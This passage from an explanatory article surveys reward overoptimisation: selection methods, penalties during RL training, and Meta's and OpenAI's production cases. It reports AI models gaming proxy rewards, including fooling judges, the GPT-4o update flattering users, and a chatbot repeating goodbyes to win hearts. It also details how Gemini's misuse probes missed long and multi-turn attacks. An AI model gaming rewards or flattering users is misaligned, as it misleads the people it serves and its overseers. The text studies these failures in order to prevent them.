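It does this by setting caution separately from the number of draws. The algorithm samples answers from the starting policy and uses their scores to estimate $\nu$ in the chi-squared formula above. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds $\nu$, and returns the first one it accepts. More draws bring the result closer to the chi-squared policy without making selection greedier. This method is impractical for the KL-penalised policy, because its multipliers are exponential. At $\lambda = 0.05$, it could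 need hundreds of millions of draws, compared with a few dozen or a few hundred for the chi-squared policy.

In tests on school maths with 8,192 draws, best-of-n with a weak reward model made a small language model 5.6% less accurate than it was with no selection, while InferenceTimePessimism made it 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n was slightly ahead, 13.1% to 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues also reported their method's results at the best $\lambda$ but did not tune n for best-of-n, which favours their method.

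Developers who use best-of-n may only need to tune n well. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n with the right n is optimal when the aim is to win comparisons rather than maximise the average true score. Best-of-n is still exploitable when n is too large, so the paper adds a regularised version that doesn't get worse with more draws.

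### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to choose n. They prove that the average true score changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

For best-of-n, the reason is fairly simple. Rank a prompt's answers by proxy score, let $u$ be an answer's position in that ranking from 0 to 1, and let $g(u)$ be the average true score at that position. The winner of n draws ranks below $u$ with probability $u^n$. The average true score $V(n)$ therefore changes with n at the rate

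$$V'(n) = \int_0^1 g'(u)\, u^n \ln\frac{1}{u}\, du$$

A larger n shifts the weight in this integral towards high-ranked answers. If $g$ rises and then falls, the falling part gains weight relative to the rising part, so $V'$ can switch from positive to negative but not back.

This argument holds only if $g$ has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true score, which is too general. Suppose the true score is 1 for answers between the 45th and 55th percentiles and for the top 1%, and 0 for the rest. The average true score is then 0.110 with one draw, 0.120 with two, 0.078 with six and 0.395 with 50, so it has two turning points. A developer who stopped at two draws would miss most of the possible gain.

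Their procedure, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves $V'(n) = 0$. In their worked example, $g(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the 100th. The solution is $n = \sqrt{156}$, or about 12. On a scale where the best answers score 1, the average true score is 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 and 0.03 with 1,000.

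HedgeTune needs true scores for the outputs concerned, but it may not need many. In best-of-1,000, 99% of winners come from the top 0.46% of answers by proxy score. A developer who has drawn 10,000 answers to each of ten prompts could therefore check this level of selection by accurately labelling the top 46 or so for each prompt, about 460 in total, although ten prompts may not represent all the others. The same 460 labels would be almost useless as training data, since Gao and colleagues' proxies barely beat chance with fewer than 2,000 comparisons. They help here because they measure the scoring model's errors on the answers most likely to be selected, though they don't correct those errors.

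The labels do have to reflect the right standard. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger model too expensive to use on every output, but HedgeTune will then miss any error that the stronger model shares with the proxy.

A developer with enough labels doesn't need the theorem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that a single pool of scored outputs gives the value of best-of-n at every n up to the size of the pool. In a pool of 1,000, for example, the top-ranked output would be the highest-scoring of ten random draws 1% of the time, and the second-ranked output 0.99% of the time. Averaging the outputs' true scores, weighted by these probabilities, gives the value at n = 10. Repeating this for each n produces a curve that can change direction any number of times but ends at the size of the pool.

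The same kind of check can set other controls. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several language models and reward models, and uses a small set of true scores to choose each one's weight. The calibrated combination kept improving with more samples and outperformed best-of-n.

### Trials in full reinforcement learning

Choosing among finished answers is easier to control than training a policy, and newer training experiments give little evidence that the KL penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge, without the penalty and at four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. A much larger judge supplied the true scores. The policies exploited the smaller judge in similar ways at every strength, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result on much older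 models.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploitation often happens at sharp peaks, where a small change such as new formatting makes the proxy score jump. True quality rarely changes so abruptly, so a sharp peak is probably an error. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of the average proxy score from the training objective, which steers training towards policies whose scores hardly change when their parameters do.

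In one run, a small model learned school maths using scores from a judge that had the correct answers. The gradient grew sharply just as the model began to fool the judge, and the true score collapsed. With the new penalty, the true score did not collapse. Across Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, which also covered reward models and rule-based scoring, the method did better than a KL penalty. But they do not show that it avoids broad, flat errors, which could include a steady preference for longer answers.

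Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, try to penalise only the exploitation. During training, a language model periodically reviews the policy's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies these penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results. The gains remained even after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. The method depends on a language model detecting each habit and classing it as bad, so it could miss errors that look like good work.

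### The price of caution

Most of these methods can't tell an overrated answer from a rare and excellent one. In the three-answer example, suppose the third answer really deserved its score of 3. Training with $\lambda = 0.25$ would then give an average true score of 2.86, while the safer setting of $\lambda = 1$ would give 0.44 and the chi-squared policy 1.03. The proxy scores and probabilities are the same in both versions of the example, so choosing between the settings requires a true score for the third answer.

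The loss can be large in practice. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulation, the policy controls lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The best penalised policy improved the true score from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true score reached −2.65. The penalties prevented the collapse to −29.57 that happened without them, but the policy achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. Capping the score would rule out heavy tails, but it has a similar drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore very large profits and losses if its reward were capped.

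Some developers have decided that the KL penalty's drawbacks outweigh its benefits when they trust the scorer. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two recent families of language models whose developers dropped the penalty for tasks scored by fixed rules. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it when the scorer is a reward model or a prompted judge risks exploitation.

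## Scoring models in production

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had a true score to check against, even if it came only from a larger model. In a product, nobody knows the true score of most outputs, and a new version usually differs from the old one in several ways. Unlike most laboratories, developers can run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare what the users do. Such a test can show which version did better by some measure of behaviour, but it can show why only if the versions differ in a single respect.

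### How Gemini's misuse probes pool their scores

Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. There is a set of activations for every token, so a probe has to combine many token scores into one score for the whole text. The simplest way is to average them. If token $j$ scores $v_j$ and the text has $n$ tokens, the result is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

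An attention probe also learns a second number for each token, $s_j$, which sets how much that token counts:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Both methods can work on short texts and fail on long ones. To use invented figures, suppose each token in a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and a result above 0 means "harmful". Suppose also that the attention probe gives each harmful token 400 times the weight of an ordinary one.

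| Text | Average | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 100 of them harmful | 1.5 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 900,000 tokens, 100 of them harmful | −1.00 | −0.79 | 4 |

In the long text, the ordinary tokens outweigh the harmful ones even with attention. A 400-fold weighting is more than enough for short texts, so training on them does little to increase it.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold, a harmless text of 200 tokens will almost never trigger the probe, while one of 900,000 tokens will trigger it about 9% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that computes the attention-weighted average within every run of 10 consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. A cluster of suspicious tokens can still produce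 a high score however long the text is, and a single odd token usually has less effect.

### What the probes missed

The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times, then chose the best run and its threshold using separate validation data, which was also short. When choosing, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

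Kramár and colleagues deliberately used test inputs that differed from the training data. They made the long inputs by placing coding requests or attacks before, after or among the contents of software repositories. The long inputs with harmless requests averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Scoring model | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
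|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Attention in windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long training inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The first four probes learned from the same labels, so the change in pooling is what cut the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 3%. Training a probe with ordinary attention on labelled long inputs worked about as well, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations of such long texts don't fit in the training hardware's memory.

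Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable architecture and diverse training data to generalise broadly. Their evidence is stronger for the architecture than for the data. All the probes in the table missed at least a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, which suggests that 41 training examples of such attacks were too few, but the main results don't include a probe trained on many more, or on none. The new pooling helps only when the test data differ from the training data. On public datasets where the two matched, ordinary attention probes did slightly better.

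An automated search reached a similar design. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results, tried about 2,500 probe architectures and arrived at forms of maximum pooling. Because the search used some long inputs to rank candidates, its success is weaker evidence that a probe can handle long inputs when none were used to develop it.

### Referring uncertain cases to a language model

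Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The system passes a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends the requests in between to Flash. The best setting referred 8% of inputs to Flash according to the paper's main text, or about 3% according to an appendix, and made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone. One cascade did better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Referring more requests than the best setting did made results worse, since the probe correctly classifies some requests that Flash gets wrong. However, the error bars are wide, and most of the settings overlap.

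A cascade helps only if the probe is uncertain when it is wrong. In the invented example, averaging gives the long attack almost the same score as a text with no harmful tokens, so the cascade would let the attack through without sending it to Flash. Better pooling is therefore still necessary.

Google used these findings when it put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. But the error rates come from constructed test sets and would be hard to measure in live traffic. Staff can find false alarms by reviewing the requests that a probe flags, but they have no list of the attacks it missed. If one request in 100,000 were an attack and the probe missed 3% of attacks, staff would have to read about 3.3 million requests to find one miss.

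Later work has again changed both the architecture and the data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces pooling with a small recurrent network that updates its score at every token as the monitored model writes. The network's training data include long records of AI agents at work, some from real deployments. The paper reports that the network is more accurate than linear and attention probes. Updating the monitored model can also shift the probe's inputs, which are that model's activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats monitors outdated by such updates as a separate problem from a new probe's accuracy.

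### Refreshing preference data at Meta

Reward models have a similar problem whenever a developer improves the policy they score. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chat models, states that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless the training data include answers from the latest policy. Meta therefore collected new human comparisons every week, more than 1.4 million in all, while training five successive versions of the chat model.

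The report gives no accuracy figures for a reward model that didn't receive fresh data. Each weekly batch also enlarged the dataset, so the improvement over time could have come from more labels as well as from more relevant ones. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports a small result consistent with Meta's claim. A reward model trained on answers from several well-known language models agreed with human assessors on only 56% of pairs written by the model it was meant to train.

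*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives better figures. It describes 15 versions of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tested reward models with four different training cutoff dates on preference pairs from four batches collected in late 2024.

| Last batch in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
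|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did poorly on later batches, and accuracy jumped once training included those batches. More data alone can't explain this, because three more batches raised accuracy on the September pairs by less than two points. A change in standards probably doesn't explain it either, since Meta kept its instructions to annotators nearly constant.

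The policy's steady movement may not be the cause, though, because the September model lost 15 points at once and then stayed level, rather than getting steadily worse with each batch. Nie and colleagues think each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. Pairs from the same batch may also share annotators or chatbot characters, which would make that batch easier for a reward model trained on it.

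Another experiment varied the accuracy of the labels. Three annotators judged each pair. Nie and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one annotator's label picked at random. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the first model scored 70.9% and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% before training. The first model had fewer training pairs, which may have offset some of the benefit of cleaner labels. Clean labels were much more useful for testing, because on test pairs with a single random label, all the models scored 59% to 60% and the benefit of training hardly showed. Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgements about which reply is more engaging.

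### A failed release and its control group

The twelfth version of Meta's characters is a clear case of overoptimisation in a real product. A reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, whereas successful versions had usually scored 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, it preferred the new replies only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the number of people who engaged barely changed.

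The control group shows that this version did no better with users, despite its high score. Optimisation may not have been the only reason, because the versions also differed in their data and training. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats 65% as the limit. The next three versions stayed within that limit and did better, but it is only a rough guide because it is based on one failure.

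In a narrower A/B test, Nie and colleagues compared two policies trained from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts raised engagement among active users by 10.6%. This is good evidence that relevant inputs help, but the test changed the prompts used to train the policy, not the labels used to train the reward model.

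### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

Fresh inputs don't help if the labels record the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update four days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

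OpenAI published a fuller account within days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

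Of the three sources of error, this looks most like a wrong target. A thumbs-up can accurately record that someone enjoyed an answer even if the answer was bad advice, so collecting more ratings of the same kind, or recording them more carefully, would not have fixed the problem. The A/B test before release supports this reading. Users who tried the update seemed to like it, and they would probably have liked it less if the main fault had been a scoring model that misjudged what users like.

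OpenAI calls its public explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without the ratings. We therefore can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, the weight OpenAI gave them, or the other changes.

Neither the reward nor the release process caught the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for it, and released the model although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

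### The same kind of signal in a controlled trial

Meta ran the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages users would give a heart emoji, called a Love reaction. They then trained three policies, varying only the weight on this score, and randomly assigned users to them.

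| Weight on Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Here the weight on user feedback clearly caused the changes. The reward model was also good at its assigned task. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. Training with it still made the assistant less helpful by Meta's own measure.

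The farewells show how a wrong target and a shortcut can combine. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimised policy sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both optimised policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their trial makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but does not confirm it.

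Nie and colleagues found similar biases in models that predict whether users will give a thumbs-up. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, or gave a thumbs-up during friendly closing remarks. Meta used these models to help select training examples but kept them out of reinforcement learning.

### Tracing a habit to its reward

Developers can sometimes narrow down a cause without an A/B test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Users who chose the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

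Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks lead to both goblins and high scores. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where OpenAI had not applied the reward. Creature words rose during training by nearly the same proportion in those answers as in answers written with the instructions. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.
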